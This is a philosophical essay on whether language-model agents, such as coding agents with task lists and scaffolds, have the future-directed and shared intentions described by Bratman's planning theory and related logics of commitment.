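# Whether language-model agents have the future-directed intentions that shared intention requires

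## Plans, intentions and language-model agents

A person has a future-directed intention when she settles now on doing something later, as when she decides on Monday to visit the zoo on Thursday. Two or more people have a shared intention when they intend to do something together and not merely side by side. Many philosophers explain shared intention in terms of what each participant intends and how those intentions are related. Language-model agents are a new and difficult case for such accounts. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools and memory. It writes plans, keeps task lists and may work alongside other agents, but researchers disagree about whether anything in it is an intention. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, left open whether artificial systems have internal states that could justify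 attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. The question is still open, although agents have improved a great deal since then.

Suppose two coding agents are working on the same web service. One is migrating the service's data to a new database layout, and its task list includes "update the client after the migration". The client is the program customers use to reach the service. The other agent, which is clearing out old code, reads this entry, concludes that the client will soon no longer need the old interface, and deletes that interface. If the client never gets its update, customers lose the service. The example leaves open whether the first agent intended to update the client or only had a sentence about doing so on its list. People rely on alarm clocks and timetables without sharing an intention with them, and the second agent may have relied on the entry in the same way.

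Software that works roughly like this already exists. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an experimental feature, off by default, that runs several agents as a team. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the agents coordinate through messages and a shared task list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and one task can depend on another, so no agent can claim the client update until the migration is finished. When an agent completes the migration, Claude Code unblocks the later task. An ordinary program thus handles the wait, which would require memory and some resolve from a person. Unless the lead agent has assigned the task, any free teammate can then pick it up, including one that had no part in writing it. An agent that finds the task on the list learns that the work is due, but may not learn which agent, if any,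 intends to do it.

### Belief, desire and intention

Everyday psychology explains what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief concerns how things stand, a desire inclines a person towards some outcome, and an intention settles what the person will do. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) separates intention from desire with an example. He can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but he could not rationally intend both. He also points out that people sometimes settle on one of several options that their beliefs and desires leave equally attractive, so settling must add something to those beliefs and desires. Bratman concludes that intentions are a distinct kind of state, and he rejects the desire-belief model, which treats an intention as nothing more than a suitable combination of desires and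 beliefs.

Bratman's planning theory treats intentions as elements of partial plans that persist, guide conduct and shape further reasoning. Suppose researchers showed that a language model represents the state of a database accurately, and that training had given it a tendency to favour finishing tasks. They would have found something like a belief and something like a desire, but on Bratman's theory they would still have to look for an intention.

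The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. If the first agent in the example has intentions at all, it copies a table *with the intention of* moving the data, and it intends the client update *for the future*. Bratman similarly distinguishes intending to start his car later today from intending to start it now.

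Future-directed intention was a problem for the philosopher Donald Davidson's early account, which explained the intention with which a person acts as a way of redescribing the action in terms of her reasons. Someone who intends to write a book review may not yet have opened the book, so there is no action to redescribe. Davidson called this "pure intending", and accepting it led him to accept intention as a state in its own right. The task-list entry is a similar case. An observer can compare an agent's account of its present work with the commands it is running, but while the migration is still under way, the agent may be doing nothing that relates to the client.

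Philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe do not grant that future-directed intention is a distinct mental state. They hold that to intend something is already to be under way towards doing it, however faintly. On this view, a person who intends to go to the zoo next Thursday is, in a sense, already on the way there. Critics point to intentions that seem to involve no progress, such as intending to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, and to the difference between buying flour for a cake and starting to bake it a week later. An Anscombean would look for a language-model agent's intentions in its whole course of action rather than in a state inside it. Most philosophers since Davidson have treated intention as a mental state, and arguments about language models tend to start from that view.

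### Why the individual kind comes first

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells a case from John Searle. Strangers in a park run to a shelter because it has started to rain; on another day, dancers make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are doing something together, and Searle attributes the difference to what they intend. A reductive account explains that difference in terms of ordinary individual intentions. In Bratman's version, two house-painters each intend that they paint the house together, and further conditions link their intentions. On this account, two coding agents, like the two painters, can share an intention only if each has intentions of its own.

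The difficulty remains even if shared intention cannot be reduced to ordinary individual intentions. Searle thinks a "we-intention" is a basic attitude that no set of ordinary intentions adds up to, but he still places it in the head of each participant. A theorist could instead attribute the intention to the group itself, but would then have to accept an additional thinker wherever people act together, which Searle refuses to do.

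### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a neural network, a large web of numerical weights which training has adjusted until the network predicts text well. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the example of "To be or not to", after which the model might give "be" the highest probability. Software then picks one token by sampling, which means drawing it according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and feeds the longer sequence back in. The model therefore produces a plan one token at a time, and because the draw is usually partly random, two runs from the same starting text can produce different plans.

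In each pass, the model turns every token into a list of numbers and revises those numbers layer by layer, using information from other tokens in the text. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, as distinct from its weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use.

Inferring that a system cannot intend anything because it predicts tokens is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy". The inference mistakes the objective that shaped the system for a full account of what the system does, and it leaves out the later training that turns a raw text-predictor into an assistant. Rejecting this inference does not show that models have intentions.

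What turns the model into an agent is the program around it, the scaffold (engineers also say "harness"). Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A run goes like this:

1. The scaffold puts together a prompt: standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the folder in which the agent is working, and the user's request.
2. The model generates tokens. The result is either a message to the user or a tool call, for example a request to list the files in that folder.
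3. If it is a tool call, the scaffold runs the command and appends both the call and its output to the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message to the user and no further tool call.

One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex offers a tool named update_plan, which takes a plan and an optional explanation. Writing "update the client after the migration" in the plan is mechanically just another tool call. The model generates the words, and the scaffold includes them in the prompt for the next step along with everything else.

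### What lasts from one call to the next

The model keeps no record of the run between calls. Codex sends the whole conversation again with every request, and Bolin describes each request as stateless, meaning that the server does not need to store the previous one. The run continues from one call to the next through the context, which is the text the model can read when it produces its next output.

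Activations belong to a single computation, but they depend on the weights and the text, so the same model running on the same text will compute roughly the same activations again. In practice, the server often reuses the earlier computation to save money. If some plan-like state arises in the model as it processes the words "after the migration", that state can recur at every later call if the text up to those words hasn't changed.

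The text in an agent's context changes during a long job. Every model has a context window, which limits the total number of input and output tokens in one call. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the full history with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the model wrote a summary to replace the history. The current version includes an encrypted item that Bolin says "preserves the model's latent understanding" of the conversation. This is an engineer's interpretation of something users cannot read. If the replacement leaves out the client update, the agent can recover the plan only from outside the context.

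Developers have built ways to store an agent's records outside the context window. Long-running agents need this storage because each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", according to an Anthropic remark quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. The hosted service in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* keeps a log of every event outside the context window. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The scaffold can also return an older stretch of the log to the model's context, which the engineers wanted because it is hard to know which tokens later turns will need. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model can write and update files that remain available in later sessions. Claude Code keeps its task list on the user's disk.

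Over a long run, an agent's plan persists mostly as stored text, which affects the model only when something loads it back into the context. Even then, the agent may stop before completing the plan. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, and added context resets to the scaffold to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 did not show this tendency in the same scaffold. Different models can therefore act differently on the same task list, which makes it hard to infer an agent's intentions from its files.

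### Three candidates for the intention

The most visible candidate is the written plan, either the task-list entry or a similar line in a scratchpad, where a model writes free working notes before it acts. Bratman notes in a footnote to his paper that "plan" can mean an abstract structure, something like a function from circumstances to actions, which may describe the planning of many different people. It can also mean the state of *having* a plan, which is the sense he needs for his theory. A file can record a plan in the first sense without having any intention, as a cookery book does.

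The comparison may be too quick, though, because an agent keeps using its entry. Suppose the model gives equal probability to two plans, one that updates the client before the migration and one that updates it afterwards. A random draw picks one, and its text becomes part of the input to every later step, while the rejected plan leaves no trace. That looks a little like Bratman's case of a person who settles between equally attractive options, but it could also be a recorded coin toss. Which description fits depends on how the text affects the later steps.

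Another candidate for the agent's intention is the goal stated in the prompt. The user may have begun the run with "move the service to the new database and keep it working", and that sentence stays in the context on every call, at least until compaction. It probably explains why the entry about the client exists. But the user wrote it, and it expresses what the user wants. Millière and Buckner report that, for the philosopher Patrick Butlin, a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most language-model agents get their goals from designers, so on his account they don't have desires.

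It is less clear whether they also fall short of intention. An employee with no personal wish to file a report can still intend to file it because her manager asked, and the intention is still hers. A larger difference between the prompt and an intention is that the prompt leaves the means open. The user doesn't mention the client or specify when anyone should update it.

The remaining candidate is a state in the model's activations. *What's the Plan?* (Maar et al., 2026) reports experiments on models that write rhymes. The experiments used steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model is running. Steering at the end of one line changed both the rhyme at the end of the next line and the words leading up to it. So before the model had written any of the second line, its activations already contained something that influenced how the line would end.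 The effect appeared in models with as few as one billion weights, which is small by current standards. This is evidence that the models look ahead by one line, but the client update may be hundreds of tool calls away and come after a compaction.

Researchers also disagree about how much such methods can settle. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that attempts to match a model's internal features to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile to answer the question, and that researchers should ground the work in behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) examines both what a model represents internally and what it is disposed to do.

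The candidates for an agent's intention can differ, so it matters which one a piece of evidence concerns. For example, the entry about the client may still be on the list after the user has told the agent to leave the client alone. The written plan then conflicts with the stated goal, and neither shows what the model's activations are steering towards. If an experimenter deletes the entry and the agent updates the client anyway, the experimenter has learned that the agent didn't need this entry, but may have learned little about the stated goal or the activations.

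There are three views on whether language-model agents have intentions. The first ascribes intentions to the agent as a whole, meaning the model together with its scaffold and stored text. A middle view is that models contain representations which resemble intentions but lack commitment, the state of being settled on one option among incompatible ones. The AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, an interview with the philosopher, covers a subject close to this view. The most sceptical view is that a written plan only describes what an agent is likely to do, as a weather forecast does with rain.

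## What a state must do to count as a future-directed intention

The planning theory identifies intentions by what they do. Bratman starts from what people gain by settling matters in advance. Someone who has decided to visit the zoo on Thursday can buy a ticket, turn down a lunch invitation and tell a friend where to meet her. Her plan coordinates her activities over several days, both with one another and with her friend's. Because the ability to plan helps with very different kinds of goals, Bratman calls it "a kind of universal means". This description does not restrict intentions to human beings.

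*Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects the assumption that intending is a plan-like state. It proposes that a person who acts with an intention to do something is either doing it intentionally or failing in some intentional attempt to do it, and that the successes and failures have no state in common. If that is right, it is misguided to look for such a state in either people or machines.

### Partial plans and their work

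On Bratman's theory, plans are partial and hierarchical. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack 1988) describes someone who plans to give a lecture, pick up a book on the way back, attend a meeting and collect her child from school. Her plan is partial because she hasn't decided what to do between the meeting and the school run. It also includes the end of buying the book but not all the means, since she hasn't decided which route to take to the bookshop or how to pay. When she later decides to pay by card, that intention falls under her intention to buy the book, which makes the plan hierarchical. She has good reason to leave the details for later, since she can't foresee much of what will affect them.

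The lecturer needs plans because thinking takes time. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best action at every moment, but a real one would find that the world had changed while it was calculating. Once she has decided to buy the book, she doesn't reconsider each time she passes another shop (stability). If she still has the intention when the lecture ends, and nothing interferes, she will normally at least try to get to the shop (guidance). A mere desire for the book might not have this effect. Because of the intention, she also has to work out how to get there and pay, and she rules out a lunch invitation on the far side of town (filtering). She can plan her evening on the assumption that she will have the book by then.

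How much an intention rules out depends on how much of the plan the agent has filled in. If a shopper plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can't consistently plan to buy a book with cash, but she can plan to buy it without settling how to pay, since she could use a card. To find out whether a coding agent's plan filters its options, we therefore first need to know what the agent has settled. A plan to update the client after the migration rules out deleting the client, but it leaves open almost everything about how to update it.

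### The norms on intentions

Conflicting plans can't coordinate anything, and Bratman derives a norm of consistency from this. A person's intentions are weakly consistent if she could combine them into one plan without contradiction. They are strongly consistent if that plan could also succeed in a world where her beliefs are true. Other things being equal, rationality requires strong consistency.

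Agglomeration is the related idea that if it is rational to intend A and rational to intend B, it should be rational to intend both. Beliefs about what is likely don't combine this way. Someone may reasonably think she has a 60 per cent chance of finishing a paper and a 60 per cent chance of winning a match, but if the two are independent, her chance of doing both is only 36 per cent. Bratman uses this difference to argue against the suggestion that intending to do something involves believing that one will more likely than not do it.

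Means-end coherence requires an agent who intends an end to settle on the necessary means in time to use them. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez, 2020) gives a more exact version due to the philosopher John Broome, on which rationality requires you to intend a means if you intend the end, believe that the end will fail without the means, and believe that the means won't come about unless you intend it. Broome needs the last condition because some means will come about anyway. If you intend to fly to Venice tomorrow and must wake at six, but your neighbour's donkey wakes you at six every morning, you needn't intend to wake then. Similarly, a coding agent needn't intend to wait for the migration to finish before updating the client if its scaffold holds back the update until then.

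These norms are mostly standards to which an agent with intentions must be sensitive, rather than descriptions of how it regularly behaves. In Bratman's example, he intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but knows that he may well forget once he is on his bicycle. He plans to stop without believing that he will. Bratman thinks it would be irrational, but conceptually possible, to intend to stop while believing that he wouldn't. So a single lapse, or a single pair of conflicting plans, doesn't prove that an agent has no intentions.

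Perfect regularity doesn't prove that a system has intentions. A calendar program that blocks double bookings never holds inconsistent appointments, but it doesn't reason about what to do, and consistency is a demand on such reasoning. A cyclist who planned to stop at a shop, but remembers only when he is halfway home, either turns round or gives up his plan. Responding to a noticed conflict in this way is better evidence of intention than perfect consistency. Some regularity is still necessary, since a state that never affected conduct or further planning would not play the role of an intention.

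Some philosophers deny that rationality requires coherence as such. Núñez, borrowing a label from Bratman, calls them "myth theorists". If they are right, an agent with conflicting intentions needn't be at fault, but its plans will still coordinate badly. The part of the theory about what intentions do could therefore still be correct.

### Two targets

A goal can guide a system's behaviour without the system intending it. Bratman's best-known example is a video game in which a player tries to steer a missile into a target. The game is hard and he doubts that he will succeed, but if he hits the target through skill, he hits it intentionally. Suppose he now plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and knows that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets. Hitting either one earns a reward, and each shot is difficult, so it makes sense for him to try for both.

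Suppose the player hits target 1, and suppose that hitting it intentionally required an intention to hit it. He was trying just as hard for target 2, so he must have intended to hit that too. He would then have been irrational, because he knew the two intentions could not both succeed. But he was playing sensibly, so Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither target in particular, although he may have intended to *try* for each.

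Bratman argues that each target separately guides one of the player's hands, in reply to the objection that the player intentionally hits only "one of the two targets" and intends no more than that. The player adjusts his aim at target 1 by watching target 1, and stops when he sees that he has hit it. So a goal can closely guide what an agent does, how it corrects errors and when it stops, even if the agent does not intend to achieve it. A coding agent, for example, might write two alternative repairs for the same fault in separate copies of the code, knowing that it can merge only one. Each repair guides much of the agent's work, but the agent need not intend to merge either until it settles on one.

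Núñez reports that critics have used the same example against the consistency norm. They argue that having something as a settled object of pursuit is the same as intending it, so the player does intend to hit each target. Since he isn't irrational, they conclude that the norm is wrong. Núñez offers a weaker norm that such critics could accept. It forbids you to intend a second end only if you believe that *intending* it would defeat the first. The player is a poor enough shot that intending to hit target 2 won't stop him from hitting target 1. If target 2 were so easy that he would certainly hit it once he intended to, intending to hit it would defeat his pursuit of target 1.

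The dispute matters for experiments. If an agent pursues two unlikely goals that can't both be achieved, Bratman would say that it doesn't intend both and his critics would say that it does, but neither side has to fault the agent. Both would find it harder to excuse an agent that adopts a second plan it expects will make the first fail.

### Persistent goals

Computer scientists took up the theory because they wanted to specify when an artificial agent may abandon a goal. In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, proposed a logical definition of commitment, which they called a persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set it out in full. With the original's GOAL where Creel and colleagues write CHOOSE, it runs:

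(P-GOAL x p) ≡ (GOAL x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]

- x is an agent and p is a proposition, for example "the client works with the new database".
- ≡ means "is defined as", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".
- (BEL x p) means that x believes p, or more exactly that p holds in every course of events compatible with x's beliefs.
- (GOAL x p) means that p holds in every course of events that x has chosen. These have to be among the ones x believes possible.
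- □¬p means that p is false from now on, so that it will never come true.
- (LATER p) means that p is false now but will be true at some time.
- (BEFORE q r) means that if r ever comes true, q comes true first.

An agent has a persistent goal p when it has p as a goal for later, believes that p is not yet true, and won't drop the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done the action immediately after believing that it was about to do so. Requiring this belief excludes cases where the agent does the action by accident. Creel and colleagues point out that such an agent also keeps track of its attempts. If it knows that an attempt failed but still thinks success is possible, it keeps the goal and is disposed to try again.

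The definition is too strict for most plans. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, call an agent that meets it "fanatically" committed, and they add an escape clause that also lets the agent drop p when it comes to believe that q, its reason for having the goal, is false. If the user cancels the migration, the agent no longer has a reason to update the client, but without the clause it would have to carry on because the update is neither done nor impossible. The clause brings the definition closer to stability in Bratman's sense, which is resistance to reconsidering *without good reason*. But q has to be specified in advance, and good reasons to reconsider are often hard to foresee.

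The logic also has faults. Creel and colleagues report an objection by the computer scientist Munindar Singh that, under the 1990 definition, an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An agent with a persistent goal must believe that the goal is not yet achieved, but an agent that has just run a test can't believe that it hasn't just run it. Their repair ties each intended action to an expected outcome, so that the goal of a lumberjack's second stroke is a deeper cut than his first.

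Cohen and Levesque (1990) define intention in terms of beliefs, goals and the order in which they change. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, instead give intention equal standing with belief and desire and don't reduce it to them, which is closer to Bratman's view. Cohen and Levesque's approach is attractive for language-model agents because it describes a pattern over time without specifying what mechanism must produce it. However, it presupposes that someone can establish what the agent believes and what its goals are.

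### A filter and an override

The design that Bratman, Israel and Pollack published in 1988 describes a mechanism: a belief-desire-intention architecture, meaning one that contains fairly direct representations of beliefs, desires and intentions. The design was a high-level specification, but software of this type already existed. *Planning Agents* names PRS, a 1987 program, as the first implemented architecture of the kind.

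The 1988 design keeps the plans an agent has adopted separate from its library of recipes, which are plans it knows about. A means-end reasoner proposes ways of filling in the adopted plans, and an opportunity analyser proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. A compatibility filter checks every proposal against the adopted plans. The agent then deliberates about the compatible options, and the result becomes a new intention. The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation, and the designers accept that it may be "leaky" and let through some options that conflict with the plans.

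An agent that only filtered options would be too stubborn. A second component, the filter override, lists conditions under which an option deserves attention even though it is incompatible with the agent's plans. If an option meets one of these conditions, the agent reconsiders the plan it conflicts with. Bratman and colleagues call the agent cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it doesn't. They illustrate both with Rosie, an imaginary repair robot that sets out to fix a faulty screen by replacing its picture tube.

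| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, because this is far cheaper |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, because the small gain costs more in thinking time |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, because she ends up where she started |
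| A spare tube that is worse than hers | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube that is slightly better, and easy to assess | Carries on | No |
| A spare tube that is slightly better, but slow to assess | Carries on | Yes, because she has other work to do |

No setting of the override gets all six cases right. Rosie will waste more time if her designers make her readier to reconsider, and miss more improvements if they make her less ready. So an agent that passes over a slightly better option may be doing what a well-designed planner does. We can tell little about an agent's stability from how often it sticks to its plan unless we also know how much time reconsidering would have taken and how much it would have improved the plan.

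Rosie's design has an identifiable store of intentions. The contents count as intentions because the reasoner and the filter use them, not because of the store's label. A language-model agent has a task list but usually no separate filter, so the model itself would have to do the filter's job when it reads the list, and whether it does is an empirical question.

### What sharing adds

Bratman gives his fullest conditions for shared intention in a 2014 book. Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, lists them in a form that uses "J" for any joint activity, such as painting a house. Two people share an intention to J if:

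- each intends that they J, by way of both their intentions and with each responding to what the other plans and does, so that their subplans mesh;
- each believes that they will J in this way if the intentions persist, and that each intention depends on the other for its persistence;
- the intentions do depend on each other in this way;
- all of this is common knowledge between them.

A further condition is that the action itself must result from the same mutual responsiveness. Bratman claims only that the conditions are sufficient. Ludwig suspects that the intentions in the first condition alone are enough, and other accounts require even less.

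The first condition requires each person to intend *that we J*, which goes beyond intending her own part. Ludwig imagines four neighbours around a courtyard who are each practising the national anthem for an audition. Each knows that the others sing at six with their windows open, and plans to join in, but thinks that nobody else has noticed. Each intends that they sing it together, and they do, but they don't do it together *intentionally*, because no one's plan includes the others' intending it. The entry "Update the client after the migration" falls short in a simpler way, because it mentions only one agent's action. If that agent has an intention with joint content, it must be somewhere other than the entry.

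For two agents' plans to mesh, each agent must filter out options that conflict with the other's plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who both intend that they paint the house, although one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Bratman's solution is that each must also intend that their plans fit together. The ordinary consistency norm on my own intentions then requires me to avoid plans that clash with yours. In the coding example, the agent that deleted the old interface had read the other's entry, but treated it only as information about what was going to happen. If it had intended their plans to mesh, the entry would also have limited when it could delete the interface.

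Because the intentions in a shared intention are interdependent, each person's intention must last but must also lapse if the other's does. A line in a file fails this condition if it stays there whatever the other agent does, unless some state that uses the line is more responsive to the other agent.

Levesque and colleagues show how easily such an arrangement can collapse. Driver A is to lead driver B towards B's home until B recognises the way. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. When B stops because of engine trouble, A infers that B now knows the way and drives off. To prevent this, their definition of a joint commitment requires anyone who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible to adopt the goal of making this known to the other. They also prove that when two agents are jointly committed to something, each has an individual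 persistent goal to achieve it.

In *How to Share an Intention*, Velleman (1997) raised a puzzle against Bratman about intending "that we J". To intend something is to settle it. If I intend that we have dinner together, I must take it to be up to me whether we do, but if the dinner is shared, you have a say too. It seems that each of us must settle the matter and that neither of us can. Velleman's solution uses conditional intentions, in which each person settles what both will do on condition that the other intends likewise. Critics reply that two people who have each said "I will if you will" may not have settled anything, since both statements are as consistent with neither person acting as with both acting.

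Bratman answers that a person can intend more than she controls if she can reasonably predict the rest. For example, she can intend to work on her tan at the beach this afternoon if she can count on the sun. Likewise, I can intend that we J when I have good reason to believe that you have, or will have, the matching intention. Some philosophers doubt that I can treat you as something to predict and still act *together* with you, though predicting what someone will do doesn't imply that she does it involuntarily. But Bratman's answer depends heavily on the partner's state, because I have to predict your intention, and a reliable record of what you tend to do next would give me less than that.

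### An objection from reinforcement learning

The theory so far has assumed that an agent weighs its options, forms an intention, and then works out the means. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that this order is wrong. It draws on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn the value of actions from the difference between the outcomes they expected and the ones they got. In the model-based version, the agent also learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another, so it can simulate a series of actions before taking any of them. The abstract proposes that planning is this simulation.

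Suppose that migrating the database first succeeds with probability 0.8, that the best next step after a success is worth 10 points, and that a failure is worth nothing. Migrating first is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If updating the client first is worth 7, the agent chooses to migrate. But to calculate the 8, the agent already had to find the best next step, so it deliberated and planned in one process and selected the means along with the end. On this picture, an intention at best arises during that process, rather than preceding planning or ending deliberation.

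The evidence comes from tasks in which a first choice affects the probability that each option will be available at a second. If the experimenter changes those probabilities or the later rewards, people's first choices change too, which suggests that they look ahead while deciding. The abstract doesn't describe any test of whether a choice then persists through a long delay or keeps rival options out of consideration. An agent that ran a new simulation before every action could behave the same way in these tasks without having any lasting intention. Each simulation would also take time, and saving that time was the original reason for having plans.

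If the objection is right, researchers shouldn't expect a visible switch from weighing goals to listing steps, and a scratchpad that mixes the two would not be evidence that an agent lacks future-directed intentions. The objection does not settle what a plan does after the agent chooses it, which is what stability, guidance and filtering all concern.

### Three tests

Philosophers apply marks like these to individual cases. *Contrastive Intentions* considers whether a man named Ben intends to kill a family, and counts three facts against it: he doesn't need to find a means that would guarantee their deaths, he doesn't need to avoid options inconsistent with killing them, and he doesn't try to kill them. A language model will list steps towards almost any goal a user mentions, so for language-model agents the search for means is a poor test on its own, and the other marks are more useful.

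An agent's plan is stable if the agent keeps it when nothing relevant has changed and drops it when something has. An experimenter can test this by interrupting some runs with an irrelevant message or a trivially better option, and others with news that the task is finished, impossible or no longer wanted. The agent should keep its plan after the first kind of interruption and drop it after the second, so an agent that always carries on or always gives up fails the test.

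A plan guides an agent if it helps bring about the later action. An experimenter can test this by changing or removing the plan, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the agent's action changes in a way that matches. If the agent acts the same way regardless, the plan wasn't guiding it. A positive result is not enough to show intention, since each target guided the player's hand without the player intending to hit it.

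A plan filters options if an agent that has adopted it stops considering options that conflict with it. An experimenter can test this by giving the same choice to an agent with the plan and to one without it, and comparing which options each takes up. The choice should include compatible options as a control, because a plan that made the agent ignore everything else would not be filtering. The conflicting options should be ones that would defeat the plan if adopted. Otherwise, an agent that takes up both the plan and a conflicting option may only be doing what the player did with his two targets.

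## The view that the agent as a whole has intentions

Suppose the first coding agent does update the client. The entry on its task list, the model that read the entry, and the scaffold that brought the two together all contributed, and none of them could have done it alone. On the most generous view of language-model agents, the intention belongs to the whole system, because its parts together play the role that an intention plays in a person.

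### Files that work like attitudes

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a view of this kind about beliefs and desires. They compare the model inside an agent to a cerebral cortex, since it does most of the processing. The files around it record, in English, what the agent has observed, what it believes and wants, and what it plans. A sentence in a file has a role only because the program determines when the model reads it and what happens to the model's output. For example, "the client still uses the old layout" works as a belief if the model reads it whenever the agent is deciding what to do about the client, and the agent's decisions fit it.

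Philosophers disagree about what beliefs and desires are, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini check their claim against one theory after another.

| Theory | What a belief or desire requires | Do language-model agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism | Being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretationism (Davidson, Daniel Dennett) | Behaviour that makes sense as the rational pursuit of desires in the light of beliefs | Yes |
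| Representationalism (Jerry Fodor) | Internal states that can be true or false, that cause behaviour, and that roughly obey everyday psychology | Yes, and the states are English sentences |
| Functionalism based on everyday psychology (David Lewis) | States that fit the platitudes people accept about beliefs and desires | Yes, because designers built the files to fit them |
| Functionalism based on the science of human cognition | States that work as they do in human brains | Perhaps not |
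| Theories that require conscious experience | Dispositions to feel as well as to act | At best a borderline case, if agents aren't conscious |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument covers belief and desire but doesn't deal separately with intention, and on the planning theory no combination of beliefs and desires amounts to an intention. The same strategy could work for intention if an agent's plan had the right role. The architecture supplies part of that role, because the program feeds the plan to the model and the plan then shapes what the agent does. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep the plan when a slightly better option turns up, or that the plan will rule out any options. Their reasoning therefore supports the conclusion that if the plan passes the tests for stability, guidance and filtering, the system has an intention, whatever the system is made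 of.

This conclusion may seem to attribute intentions to too many systems. Rosie, the imaginary repair robot, has a store of plans that one component fills in and another protects, so she fits the planning theory better than most language-model agents do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer a similar worry about belief by placing systems on a spectrum of behavioural complexity, with microbes and simple sensors at one end and adult humans at the other. Self-driving cars rank well below language-model agents on this spectrum because they can represent and do much less. A robot with information only about faulty screens would presumably rank below language-model agents too.

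A defender could also accept that Rosie has a few simple intentions about picture tubes, as Bratman's theory allows. Someone who finds this absurd needs to identify what Rosie lacks. If they say she lacks consciousness, or an understanding of what her plans mean, they are objecting to functionalism in general, and the objection has little to do with language models.

### From Smallville to coding agents

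Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a set of characters in a simulated town called Smallville, which Park and colleagues (2023) describe in *Generative Agents*. Each character began with a paragraph about its job, relationships and personality. The underlying model was GPT-3.5-turbo, and the program took each character through a cycle:

1. **Observe.** The program recorded what was happening around the character, in English sentences, in a growing file called the memory stream.
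2. **Retrieve.** The stream soon became too long to use whole, so the program picked out memories that were relevant to the character's situation, using importance scores that the model had assigned.
3. **Reflect.** A few times per simulated day, the model drew general conclusions from recent memories. A character that had spent its time on music might conclude that it liked music.
4. **Plan.** The model wrote a plan for the day from a summary of the character and of the day before. The plan went into the memory stream, and the model could revise it when something unexpected happened.

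One character, Isabella Rodriguez, started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited nine others, and three of those invited more. None of the guests had planned to go to a party, and those who accepted changed their plans to include it. Isabella also asked people what they would like to do there and used their answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that it would be hard to explain why she had all these conversations if she didn't have the goal of a party.

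This looks much like planning in Bratman's sense. Isabella's plan was partial, she filled it in as she went along, and it coordinated her actions with those of other characters. But Park and colleagues were trying to create *believable* behaviour. They found that characters became less believable if they couldn't reflect or plan, which shows that the plans affected what the characters did. The finding doesn't show that a character would have kept its plan when it should have, or dropped it only for a good reason. Park and colleagues didn't claim that it would. They compared their characters to animated Disney figures and denied that the behaviour implied "genuine agency".

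Unlike the Smallville characters, the coding agents of 2026 act on real files and services. The Smallville program made every character plan each day and gave the model only a selection of memories. In Codex, the model plans when it calls the planning tool, and it normally receives the whole conversation. But a Smallville character had a continuous history, while a coding agent may start each session with only the files that earlier sessions left behind. It is therefore harder to say that a coding agent is the same planner from one day to the next.

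### Goals of their own

Isabella wanted a party because somebody had written that into her description. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, think this kind of dependence matters. On their account, an agent is a system that things can be "up to". What is up to it depends on its history, its environment and its repertoire (the ways it can interact with that environment), and its actions change all three. Every autonomous system pursues goals that someone or something gave it, but an agent also develops new goals while pursuing the old ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to get food by cracking things open with a stone may start trying to crack open other objects too.

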